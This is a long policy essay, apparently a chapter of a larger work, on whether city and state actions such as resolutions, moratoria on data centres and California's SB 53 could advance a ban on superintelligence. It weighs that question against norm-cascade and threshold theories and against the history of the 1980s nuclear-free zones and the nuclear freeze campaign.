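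Mayors can block these measures as well. In Minneapolis, two council members introduced a moratorium on data centres on 21 May 2026, according to City of Minneapolis' *Ward 11 Scorecard* (2026). Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed an ordinance regulating data centres, and the council failed to override him. Councillors then moved to fast-track new rules, according to CBS News' *After mayor rejects Minneapolis data center regulations ordinance, city council takes step*, which also described a deal that would confine data centres to downtown and cap their size, without a council vote on each project. Such a deal would not regulate the AI inside the data centres.

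Most local opponents of data centres complain about electricity bills, water, noise or tax breaks. These are good reasons for a city to act, and they attract people who have never thought about superintelligence. But a company can often win a council over with quieter cooling or a promise to pay for new power lines. Such a deal would do nothing for someone who opposes the data centre because of what its owner might train there.

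A moratorium on data centres in one city mostly moves construction elsewhere. Companies can choose from thousands of American towns and counties, some of which compete for the tax revenue. The federal government can also offer its own land, where local zoning has little force. In July 2025 the Department of Energy selected four federal sites for AI data centres.

Many moratoria at once could significantly delay the construction of frontier data centres, because few sites have enough spare power for one. If councils closed a large share of these sites to developers, companies would wait longer or pay more. They might also build abroad, perhaps in the Gulf states, where American inspectors would find it harder to count chips. Moratoria would also affect every other use of data centres, including hospital records and video streaming, while a limit on training would affect only frontier developers.

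Zoning would also miss small clusters. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires clusters of more than 16 H100 chips to be declared. Sixteen H100s together draw about 20 kilowatts, less than a typical fast charger for electric cars, so no planning office would notice such a cluster in an ordinary office building. For the largest sites, though, building permits and electricity contracts already record who is building what and where. Those records could help inspectors under a future treaty, and may be the most practical thing local governments could contribute to it.

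Cities can also put pressure on AI companies as customers. When Bloomington debated the 2023 resolution, a resident named Peter Dorfman suggested that the city refuse to use hiring algorithms trained on discriminatory data. A city could similarly refuse to buy AI from any company that is trying to build superintelligence. One city's refusal would have little effect on a company as large as Google, but a large state's might.

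### Why California matters more than most countries

State governments have broader powers than cities, and the most important AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all have their headquarters in California. A California law against developing superintelligence would apply to the offices where much of the work is done, so it could affect frontier AI more directly than a law passed in London or Ottawa.

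California's existing law is much milder. In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York followed with a broadly similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

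Neither law limits how capable an AI system can be. A company could build superintelligence in California as long as it published its plans and filed its reports. These laws could still contribute to a ban, because a government can't enforce one without knowing what companies are training. But their threshold is a hundred times higher than the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so a company could break that treaty many times before its main duties under SB 53 began.

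Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. SB 53 became law a year later without that prohibition. Bloomington's ordinance and Minneapolis's rules on data centres also passed and were then vetoed. Governors and mayors have to enforce what legislators pass and tend to hear from worried employers, so a ban probably needs the support of these officials early.

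A state can also restrict what companies sell to its residents. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, although nearly all the pork came from other states. California might similarly ban the sale of access to a superintelligent system. Such a ban would be more useful than Bloomington's because companies care about a market of 39 million people. But a company could still build the system and use it internally, which may be more dangerous than selling access to it.

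State legislators also write letters and pass resolutions asking Congress to act. Like Bloomington's June resolution, these have no legal force, but state legislators are often closer to a future seat in Congress than city officials are.

### When a higher government overrides a lower one

National law could preempt any of these laws. States can also preempt their own cities' laws, and Indiana often does. Bloom Magazine's *How State Government Restricts What City of Bloomington Can Do* reports that state law stops Bloomington from setting a minimum wage or requiring affordable units in new housing. *State Legislative Preemption in Indiana* (2018), a law review note, cites a state bill that halted Bloomington's proposed ban on plastic bags in 2016.

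The state doesn't always succeed in overruling its cities. Its legislature once slipped a section into the budget to cancel Bloomington's plan to annex neighbouring land, and the Indiana Supreme Court struck it down in 2020 because it singled out one city. A general law forbidding all Indiana cities to regulate AI would be much harder to challenge. So even if the council overrides Thomson, the ordinance will last only as long as the state legislature allows it.

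In 2025, Congress came close to overriding state and city AI laws. The House of Representatives approved a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years (Anzalone, *Proposed 10-year ban on state AI laws would repeat social media mistakes*, 2025). It was part of a large budget package that Trump called the "big beautiful bill" (University of Cincinnati, *This provision could ban AI regulation for 10 years*, 2025). The provision also covered cities and counties, so it would probably have made an ordinance like Bloomington's unenforceable.

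Mark Bartholomew, a law professor at the University at Buffalo, told Anzalone that social media had already shown the dangers of waiting to regulate. Supporters of the provision argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies down. That objection is serious for fifty detailed codes on AI products but weaker for a ban on superintelligence, since a company can comply with fifty identical prohibitions by not building it.

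The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law to replace many of them. The draft was supposed to leave alone most state rules on data-centre infrastructure and on what AI state governments buy, areas where states and cities have some of their most practical powers. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and by early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a general override.

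Courts can also find preemption when Congress hasn't mentioned it. The leading case for pledges about foreign policy is *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), which concerned a Massachusetts law aimed at companies doing business in Burma, then under military rule. From June 1996, the state kept a list of these companies, and its agencies could generally buy from one only if no comparable offer came within 10% of its price. Apple cited the law when it left Burma that year, so a state's purchasing rules can change what a large company does abroad.

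Three months after Massachusetts acted, Congress passed its own, milder sanctions on Burma and let the president tighten or lift them as conditions there changed. Congress also directed the president to develop a joint strategy with other countries. The National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, sued Massachusetts, and the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the state law. Companies could obey both laws, but the justices held that the state's penalties undermined Congress's plan by weakening the president's ability to bargain by offering to lift sanctions, punishing companies for business that Congress had chosen to allow, and complicating diplomacy with allies who objected to the state law.

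A state that refused to buy from developers of superintelligence would for now be in a stronger legal position than Massachusetts was, because Congress has no policy on superintelligence for the state's law to obstruct. The *Crosby* argument would apply only if Congress passed its own law, for example one that let the president relax limits on American companies in exchange for Chinese concessions. A state that kept stricter rules would then weaken the president's offer. Even without such a law, the federal government could challenge the state's refusal on other grounds, as it did with Oakland's nuclear-free ordinance.

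States therefore have the most freedom to act while the federal government does nothing, and could lose much of it once a president starts negotiating. Campaigners would have little reason to object if the result were a national ban, but more reason if Congress replaced strict state laws with a weak federal one. A resolution like Bloomington's doesn't face this risk, because it has no legal force for a court to remove.

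## How could a pledge change the conduct of a power that has not signed it?

A pledge can't compel the United States or China to do anything, so it has to change what somebody with more power wants or can do. It could plausibly do this in five ways. Voters may press their own national government. A norm may spread from state to state. Companies and investors may try to avoid stigma, the damage to reputation from doing what many others condemn. Signers may withhold something the non-signing power needs. People who once pledged may later hold office. A campaign can use several routes at once, but each depends on different conditions and would leave different evidence.

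### Pressure from voters and from abroad

In a democracy the most direct route is through voters. A council resolution may get a legislator's attention, but national policy will change only if enough voters would switch their votes over the issue and a candidate offers them the choice. Someone who tells a pollster that superintelligence should be illegal but votes on the cost of living puts no pressure on politicians. If this route worked, candidates in close races would take up the ban, members of Congress would mention resolutions from their own districts, and a government that had opposed a ban would start to change its position before an election. Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, so the route can't work the same way in China.

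Campaigners who cannot persuade their own government can look for allies abroad. Keck and Sikkink (1998), in *Activists Beyond Borders*, call this the boomerang pattern. A group passes information to organisations in other countries, and these lobby their own governments or an international body, which then put pressure on the government that refused to listen. These allies can link the cause to something that government wants, such as money, trade or prestige, or remind it of principles it has already endorsed.

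American campaigners could try this by asking British MPs to press their government to raise superintelligence with the American government. The British government would have to be willing to put some goodwill at risk over the subject, and the American government would have to care about losing it. The Latin American military rulers in Keck and Sikkink's book often wanted American aid and credit, whereas the American government wants much less from Britain. If the pressure still worked, American officials would be responding to British complaints about AI, or trading a concession on AI for something else.

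*Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes international organisations that are blocked at the international level and respond by recruiting local partners. ControlAI's work with British and Canadian legislators, which is part of the campaign against superintelligence, is similar. A government that knows how ControlAI obtained the legislators' signatures may discount them, since they reflect the organisation's skill at lobbying as well as local opinion. It would find Bloomington's resolution harder to dismiss on those grounds, because the idea came from a local councillor.

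### How a norm spreads

A norm is a standard of behaviour that a community considers appropriate for its members. In Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), an international norm goes through three stages. It emerges when campaigners persuade a small group of governments to adopt it. If enough governments do so, the norm reaches a tipping point and begins to "cascade", with others adopting it quickly and often without any pressure at home. Finally, governments internalise the norm and people stop arguing about it, just as few people now debate whether women should vote.

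Women's suffrage is one of Finnemore and Sikkink's main examples. Twenty states adopted it from 1848, the year of the Seneca Falls convention, to 1930, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, including some where nobody was campaigning for it. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest three motives for such latecomers. Governments want to look legitimate to other states and to their own citizens, who compare them with foreign governments; they want to show that they belong to the group; and their leaders want others to think well of them. Other states encourage them to adopt the norm through praise and criticism, sometimes backed by sanctions or rewards.

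Finnemore and Sikkink say that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it, which would now be about 65 of the 193 UN members. Council resolutions and MPs' signatures don't count toward this total, though they may help persuade a national government to adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call the figure tentative, and they knew of no theory that explained why norms reach a tipping point or predicted when they would. The figure is also based on norms that did spread. Temperance, which many women's suffrage campaigners also campaigned for, never reached a tipping point.

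It also matters which states join. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state. For the landmine ban, France and Britain may have been critical because they produced mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. The ban spread even though the United States refused to join, which Finnemore and Sikkink take as evidence that a cascade doesn't need every critical state.

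A cascade in this sense means only that many governments have adopted the norm. For superintelligence, the United States and China are critical in the strictest sense, because everyone remains exposed if either keeps developing it. The other 191 UN members could all adopt the norm and still face much the same danger.

A country that bans superintelligence alone gets almost none of the protection it wants, which makes a ban harder to spread than women's suffrage was. Women in New Zealand gained the vote in 1893 whatever other countries did. Finnemore and Sikkink also cite Keck and Sikkink's finding that norms spread well when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and when the chain from cause to harm is short. Campaigners against landmines could show photographs of people who had lost their legs. Superintelligence has no victims yet, and campaigners have to explain how a training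 run could lead to a catastrophe.

If a norm against superintelligence were spreading, governments would begin to adopt it without campaigns at home, and those that refused would begin to justify their refusal. When the United States explained why it still needed landmines in Korea, Finnemore and Sikkink treated the explanation as evidence of a norm, since without one the United States would have had nothing to explain. However, they distinguish the existence of a norm from a change in behaviour, and a government that justifies keeping its weapons has not changed its conduct.

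### Stigma, supplies and later office

Stigma works best on companies that can easily give up what people condemn. A bank that lends to hundreds of firms loses little by refusing one. Apple had far more business at home than in Burma when it left Burma in 1996. A company whose stated goal is superintelligence can't drop it so easily, but its lenders, suppliers and researchers have alternatives and may be easier to embarrass. If they responded to stigma, investors would adopt written policies that exclude such companies, loans would become more expensive, or researchers would turn down jobs and give superintelligence as the reason.

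A government can often replace a weapons contractor that drops out, so stigma may change who builds the weapons without changing the government's policy. But companies are building frontier AI largely on their own initiative, so a company that stopped would slow development even if its government wanted it to continue, unless a competitor took over its customers and staff.

Signers can also refuse to supply a site, a port, a part or a market. This works if the power needs what they control and has no quick substitute, and if they are willing to accept lost income and possible retaliation. New Zealand closed its ports to nuclear-armed ships in the 1980s, but the US Navy had other ports. The Netherlands has a stronger position in AI, thanks to ASML, but members of parliament who had signed a pledge would still have to get their government to refuse the exports. If a refusal was working, the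 signs would be delays and higher costs for the power, and probably offers of compensation or threats, since it would have little reason to respond to a refusal that didn't hurt it.

The slowest route is for signatories to win an office with real authority. They must then still hold the same view and be willing to risk political support for it. As a student in 1983, Barack Obama wrote sympathetically about campaigners against the arms race. As president he called for a world without nuclear weapons, but he also approved a costly modernisation of the American arsenal. An officeholder who goes further than their party or predecessor would have, and refers to the earlier promise, would be evidence that the pledge mattered. The signature may still have contributed little, since people who sign usually agree with the cause already, but it adds something if it makes a later retreat embarrassing.

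### What a count of signatures hides

Campaigns on all five routes tend to report their progress as a number of signatures. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed why such totals can mislead. His model covers any yes-or-no decision that depends on how many other people have already said yes, and his main example is whether to join a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does.

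Suppose ten states are considering a pledge, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The state with a threshold of 0 signs without waiting for anyone. Its signature is enough for the state with a threshold of 1, their two signatures are enough for the state with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have signed.

If one state's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, the state with a threshold of 0 still signs, but no other state joins because each is waiting for at least two signatures. The number of signatures falls from ten to one, although the average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6.

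The same rule produces both results. If N(t) is the number of signatures after round t, then

N(t + 1) = the number of states whose threshold is N(t) or lower.

The process stops when the number repeats. Starting from zero, the original group goes 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, while the altered group goes 0, 1, 1.

In Granovetter's version, two crowds of 100 people in a square differ by one person. Everyone in the original crowd riots, but only one person in the altered crowd does. Granovetter joked that newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a demented troublemaker watched by solid citizens.

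A list of signatures would be just as easy to misread. Even when all ten states have signed, the one with a threshold of 9 has done so only because the others had, and it might leave as soon as one of them did. A campaign with a single signature may be close to success. If campaigners could persuade any one more state in the altered group to sign unconditionally, the other eight would follow. In a group with a wider gap between thresholds, the same effort might bring in no others. Judging how close a campaign is to success therefore requires knowing the conditions under which the remaining states would sign.

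Chance matters too. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. In about half of these crowds, either nobody riots or only one person does. A campaign's success or failure in one country is therefore fairly weak evidence of how a similar one would do elsewhere.

A government may also give more weight to an ally's signature than to a stranger's, just as a person in a crowd may be influenced more by friends. One of Granovetter's examples is a man who will join a riot once half the crowd has. Of the 100 people around him, 48 are rioting, but 20 of the 100 are his friends, and 15 of those friends are rioting. If friends count double, the share he perceives is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so he joins.

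The United States and China might each refuse to sign until the other had. Neither would then sign first, even if all 191 other UN members had signed. They could still join together, through an agreement that bound neither until both had ratified it. Signatures from other countries could encourage them to negotiate one.

Another assumption of the model is that joining becomes more attractive as more people join. This is plausible for a riot, where a larger crowd makes arrest less likely, and for a statement that few politicians want to sign first. It may be false for a race to build superintelligence. A government that wants to dominate has more to gain from continuing once its rivals have stopped, while one that mainly fears being overtaken can stop more safely when fewer rivals remain. A campaign therefore needs to know which kind of government it is dealing with, because signatures would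 push the two in opposite directions.

### Would they have done it anyway?

A government that signs a pledge and then behaves well may have planned to behave that way all along. Crediting the pledge would then mistake a selection effect for an effect of signing. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, raised this problem against scholars who had found that states generally comply with treaties despite little enforcement and concluded that enforcement didn't matter much.

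They compared this conclusion to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now have 75% fewer rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts about the same number of mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with less practice may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments may comply with treaties because they choose ones that require little of them.

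Downs and colleagues measure the depth of a treaty by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, many well-known agreements are shallow. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers while the United States was building none. Its successor, SALT II, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. Most cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Downs and colleagues accept that later treaties on nuclear missiles made deep cuts, but point out that the collapse of the Soviet Union makes it hard to know what would have happened without them.

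Deeper treaties also need stronger enforcement, because they make cheating more profitable. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. If each threatens to retaliate for two periods when the other cheats, they can sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever can sustain a cut of no more than about 37%. The numbers depend on their assumptions, but the argument applies to any agreement that each side would gain by breaking.

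A ban on superintelligence would require much more of some countries than of others. A country with no frontier developer and no prospect of one would have to change very little, so its signature and perfect compliance would be almost no evidence that the ban changes behavior. The United States and China would have to give up work that their companies are already pursuing, and both would be tempted to cheat. Commitments that require little are the easiest to collect, so a list of signers can grow quickly without bringing either country closer to joining.

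*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein, 2005) tested for the selection effect in a case with plenty of data. By accepting Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty, a member country promises not to restrict payments to foreigners for ordinary transactions such as trade. Simmons (2000) had found that countries bound by the article were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions. But in the four years or so before countries signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31%. The IMF usually encouraged countries to sign only after they had lifted their restrictions.

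Von Stein then used a statistical model to allow for influences that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets. The estimated effect of signing fell to 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and almost vanished after that. She concluded that the treaty mainly screened out countries that weren't going to comply.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins disagreed in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), arguing that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. A government may also lift its restrictions before signing because it intends to sign, which would make that improvement partly an effect of the treaty. They found technical faults in von Stein's model and attributed much of the gap between the two estimates to her other choices, such as how to account for the passage of time.

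Simmons and Hopkins then matched between 42 and 47 signers with non-signers that had similar economies and had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years. In the year after signing, signers were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1. That interval includes von Stein's estimate of 13. They also acknowledge that matching can't rule out unmeasured differences between the two groups. There is a good case that signing had some effect at first, but little agreement about how large it was or how long it lasted.

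This evidence concerns governments that had voluntarily bound themselves by treaty. A pledge against superintelligence has to affect governments that refuse to sign, and its effect on them would probably be weaker. The selection problem also applies to these governments, since an army might scrap a weapon because it no longer works at the same time as campaigners are demanding a ban.

### A test for influence

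These objections suggest that in a convincing case, an unwilling state would have given up something it valued, the timing would fit the pressure, and its officials would have cited that pressure in their records.

To count as unwilling, a state should have opposed the demand beforehand or been investing in what campaigners wanted to stop. Otherwise it may have been about to act anyway. The state should also have given up something it still valued, such as a weapon its generals wanted or a market its companies used. This excludes the shallow concessions that Downs and colleagues describe.

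Showing that a campaign changed a state's policy takes more than finding a protest followed by a change. Von Stein advises looking at a state's conduct well before it signs as well as afterwards, and the same advice applies to states that never sign. If a government was already cutting its stocks of a weapon five years before the campaign began, the campaign may deserve little credit for later cuts. A budget crisis, a new technology or the end of a war around the same time may also explain the change.

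Records help distinguish between these explanations and can show how the pressure reached the government. Minutes and budget papers from the time are the best evidence, especially if officials discuss the harm they expect from a campaign or another government's ban. Speeches and memoirs are less reliable because politicians tend to attribute their decisions to conscience, and campaigners to their own efforts.

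Burnham's Manchester Compact would fail this test despite its timing, mainly because Britain gave up nothing of value. Apple's departure from Burma comes closer to passing because the company cited the Massachusetts law. But this is evidence that the law influenced a company, and Burma's military rulers stayed in power.

The test will miss some real influence. Governments may keep the relevant papers secret for decades, or a norm may be so effective that officials never propose the forbidden thing and so leave no record of rejecting it. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a campaign had no effect, but campaigners who want to cite an earlier ban as a precedent for superintelligence need cases that pass.

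## Did nuclear-free cities and local freeze votes change nuclear policy?

In the 1980s, hundreds of local councils in Europe, North America and the Pacific publicly opposed nuclear weapons. Almost none had any control over them, and Bloomington's council is in much the same position on superintelligence. These campaigns are old enough that historians have read some of the governments' own papers, which give better evidence of how officials responded.

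### Nuclear-free zones

Manchester declared itself nuclear-free on 5 November 1980. According to Yorkshire CND's *The Loss of Nuclear Free Local Authorities*, its council asked the British government not to make or position nuclear weapons within the city, and appealed to other councils to do the same. By March 1981, twelve more councils had sent similar requests. In an answer recorded in Hansard's *Nuclear-free Zones*, a defence minister said about 4.6 million people lived in these areas.

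The requests had no legal force, and the government had no apparent need to keep nuclear weapons in Manchester. But it wanted American cruise missiles at Greenham Common, an air base in Berkshire, and they arrived in November 1983 despite years of protest.

Councils had more power over civil defence, because the government relied on their staff and buildings to prepare for an attack. In 1982 it called off a national exercise, Hard Rock, after about twenty county councils refused to take part. This nearly passes the test for influence, since ministers wanted the exercise and gave it up because of the refusals. Regulations in force from December 1983 then required local authorities to provide emergency centres, train staff and join exercises, according to Wellcome Collection's *Nuclear Free Zones*. Some councils responded by declaring themselves nuclear-free and resisting the new duties.

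The idea also spread to the United States, where a campaigners' registry listed 84 nuclear-free cities and towns in 1984 and 132 by November 1986, according to *Nuclear war and the city* (2015). The Los Angeles Times' *Oakland Set for Showdown With Washington Over Nuclear-Free Zone* reported about 164 by 1989. Most were only statements of opinion. Of the 31 zones that existed around the end of 1983, ten were legally binding, according to Physics Today's *Cambridge nixes ban on nuclear-weapons activity*.

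Some of the binding laws were broad. The *Nuclear Free Berkeley Act* (1986) prohibited nuclear weapons work, nuclear reactors and food irradiation plants, and aimed to minimise the city's contracts with and investments in the weapons industry. Chicago gave companies two years to end any weapons work. A survey of more than 300 Chicago firms with federal contracts then found none doing such work, according to a 1990 law review note, *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance*.

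Hawaii County had something at stake because American warships visited its harbour at Hilo. It passed a nuclear-free ordinance in 1981, but in 1984 a dispute over a visit by the USS Ouellet led the council to exempt the US military. Campaigners tried to restore the original text in a 1986 ballot and lost by 65% to 35%.

Most places that declared themselves nuclear-free had nothing to give up, like most parties to the treaties that Downs and colleagues call shallow. The number of zones is therefore weak evidence of their influence.

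### Cambridge and Oakland

In November 1983, Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted on an ordinance that would have made nuclear weapons work a crime after a two-year period for converting to other work. Penalties would have included fines of up to $5,000 and 60 days in jail. The Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, which had about 1,800 employees, designed guidance systems in the city for the MX and Trident II nuclear missiles. According to Physics Today, the ordinance was the only American nuclear-free measure that would have disrupted existing weapons work.

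A poll Draper commissioned early that summer found voters two to one in favour of the ordinance. In November they rejected it by 17,331 votes to 11,667, or about 60% to 40%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Initiative to halt local nuclear-weapons development fails in Cambridge, Mass* (1983).

Between the poll and the vote, Draper organised a group called Citizens Against Research Bans. The group raised $540,000, about half from outside Massachusetts, while supporters of the ordinance raised an estimated $35,000, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Corporations Helped Halt Nuclear Free Cambridge* (1983). The group's donors included General Dynamics, Honeywell and Rockwell. A representative of Litton, a Californian contractor, said the company was worried about its associates in Cambridge and about a nearby council considering a similar law. The industry evidently thought a local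 ban could spread.

Money was only one reason for the change. The presidents of Harvard and MIT opposed the ordinance, and a Draper vice-president thought this made liberal voters feel less guilty about rejecting it. Opponents also argued that it would outlaw some teaching and arms control research, which its supporters denied. The Harvard Crimson (1983) reported that officials said Draper would leave the city if the ordinance passed. Only about 180 of its employees lived in Cambridge, so few voters risked losing their own jobs. It's impossible to say how much each of these mattered, but a majority that looked secure in June was gone by November. If Draper had moved, it would presumably have kept designing the same missiles elsewhere.

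A ballot measure against frontier AI in San Francisco could meet similar opposition from much richer companies. Polls taken before such a campaign would be a poor guide to the result.

Oakland, California, got further. In November 1988, 57% of its voters approved Measure T, which banned the production of nuclear weapons in the city, regulated their transport through it, and barred most city contracts with, and investments in, companies that made them. The measure did not exempt the federal government. Several naval bases lay nearby, and in 1989 the city notified Washington that it would try to enforce the law. It was the first nuclear-free zone to do so, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oakland Ban Draws Controversy*.

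The Justice Department sued that September, the first time it had challenged a nuclear-free zone. It said the law "seriously undermines" the Navy's ability to supply, repair and maintain ships across the Pacific. On 23 August 1990 a federal judge struck down almost all of the law, leaving only minor parts such as the signs at the city limits. The judge ruled that it conflicted with the federal government's war powers and, in part, with federal laws on nuclear energy and hazardous cargo.

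Two earlier state cases suggest why some local bans survive in court. New York courts blocked a proposed charter amendment that would have kept nuclear weapons facilities out of New York City, although the state's highest court decided the case on other grounds. In 1985 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a Cambridge regulation against testing and storing chemical warfare agents. The judges held that its effect on national defence was only "speculative and indirect", since the government could run the tests elsewhere. A city's ban is thus more likely to survive if the federal government can easily do without that city, but such a ban also does less to change national policy.

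Oakland's council reaffirmed Measure T in 1992 as far as the law allowed. In 2013 the city found that a contractor for a surveillance centre had violated the measure, according to Oakland Wiki's *Measure T*. The measure still had some influence over who worked for the city long after the Navy had stopped worrying about it.

### The freeze, from town meetings to Congress

The nuclear freeze campaign had a single demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, began drafting the proposal in December 1979. American peace groups had been asking their own country to stop first, and Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a halt that applied to both sides.

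In November 1980, the nuclear freeze won in 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on it. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, reports that 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings supported it in March 1982. The Commons' *How Vermont ended the Cold War and other lessons in grassroots power* counts 160 of 192 towns in favour. Nearly a million people joined a demonstration in New York in June 1982.

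In the autumn of 1982, freeze measures were on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties, and they passed in nine of the states and 34 of the localities. *The SDI* (Santese, 2023), which draws on the papers of the campaign and the Reagan White House, reports that the campaign counted 11.6 million votes in favour and 7.9 million against. In California, Reagan's home state, the measure got only 52.3%. Arizona was the only state to reject its measure, even though it would have done little more than require the governor to write to Washington, according to Ballotpedia's *Arizona Proposition 201, Peace Sunday and Nuclear Weapons Freeze Initiative (1982)*.

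By November 1983, more than 370 city councils, 71 county councils, and one or both chambers of 23 state legislatures had endorsed the freeze. Support in polls that year averaged 72%. The campaign for a ban on superintelligence has not yet reached this scale.

Reagan took the freeze seriously enough to attack it, telling reporters in November 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate the campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that, according to FBI and CIA officials, there was no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated the campaign. Opponents of a ban on superintelligence could easily make the same accusation about China.

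Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution on 10 March 1982. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected it in June and backed Reagan's plan to cut American and Soviet warheads by a third, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal* (1982).

On 5 August 1982, the House voted 204–202 to replace a nuclear freeze resolution with a mild one that Reagan supported. Neither version would have been binding, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November*. The White House had contacted almost every wavering member, and Reagan wrote that his phone calls had paid off (Reagan Foundation, *Diary Entry*, 1982).

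After Democratic gains in the midterm elections, the House passed a freeze resolution on 4 May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that Reagan's supporters had amended it so that any freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time. Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't* reported that both sides claimed victory. The Senate never passed the resolution.

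Twenty days later the House endorsed the recommendations of the Scowcroft Commission, a presidential panel that favoured deploying 100 MX missiles. A freeze would have stopped the MX, yet dozens of members voted for both. Because the freeze resolution was symbolic, they could tell voters that they supported a freeze, at little political risk, without voting against an actual missile.

The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and their presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, supported it, but Reagan won 49 states. Many people who wanted a freeze must have voted for Reagan, whether because they cared more about the economy or because he had persuaded them that he wanted peace too.

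### Did the freeze change Reagan's policy?

Neither Reagan nor his successor negotiated a freeze, and most of the weapons it would have stopped went ahead. If the campaign influenced Reagan, the evidence should be in smaller decisions, such as when to negotiate.

The strongest evidence comes from spring 1982. Reagan had wanted to finish a large arms build-up before starting new talks on strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers that could reach the other superpower. After Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, the White House set up an interdepartmental group to counter the freeze. Santese found that the group wanted to reassure "Americans whose anxieties are heightened by this movement" and to show quickly that Reagan shared their fear of nuclear war. On 9 May, following the group's recommendations, Reagan proposed the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), which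 he presented as ordinary government business.

A Time article from the period, *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*, also reported that Reagan's call for arms control was partly meant to defuse support for the freeze. This case passes most of the test for influence. The administration had opposed the freeze, changed its timetable soon after the pressure rose, and cited the pressure as a reason in its own papers from those months. But its concession was modest, because the talks did not stop the build-up.

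Knopf also concludes, in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), that pressure from the freeze led the Reagan administration to begin talks earlier than it had intended and work faster on its own proposals. He found that protesters had little influence over the details once negotiations were under way. In an earlier statistical analysis, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), he found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War. Knopf took part in the freeze movement as a student, but the White House papers support his account of Reagan's decision.

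Wittner goes much further, claiming that the freeze campaign and its allies abroad achieved their objectives by the early 1990s. He cites Reagan's repeated declarations, from April 1982, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." He also cites David Gergen, the White House communications director, who recalled that many of his colleagues saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of their plans for defence. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner in 1999 that officials had worried about congressional support and the 1984 election.

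These recollections show officials were worried, but a worried government may improve its public relations and leave its weapons programmes alone. Wittner's most striking evidence comes from the memoirs of George Shultz, then secretary of state. In the autumn of 1983 Reagan reportedly told him that if things got "hotter and hotter" and arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Reagan may have been thinking of protesters, but relations with Moscow were also unusually dangerous that autumn. Around the same time, he wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had left him greatly depressed.

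Wittner also writes that the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s. That claim is too strong, because the US Navy began deploying Trident II in 1990, with a guidance system from the laboratory that Cambridge had voted not to restrict.

Congress did restrain one programme, the MX missile. In December 1982 it refused Reagan's request to start manufacturing the missile immediately. In *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) credited the freeze movement with this defeat and wrote that no modern president had previously lost a vote over an important weapons appropriation. Congress eventually limited the programme, against Reagan's wishes, to 50 missiles, half the number the Scowcroft Commission had recommended. However, many members also doubted that the missiles would survive a Soviet attack in their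 planned silos, and some would have opposed the MX without a freeze campaign.

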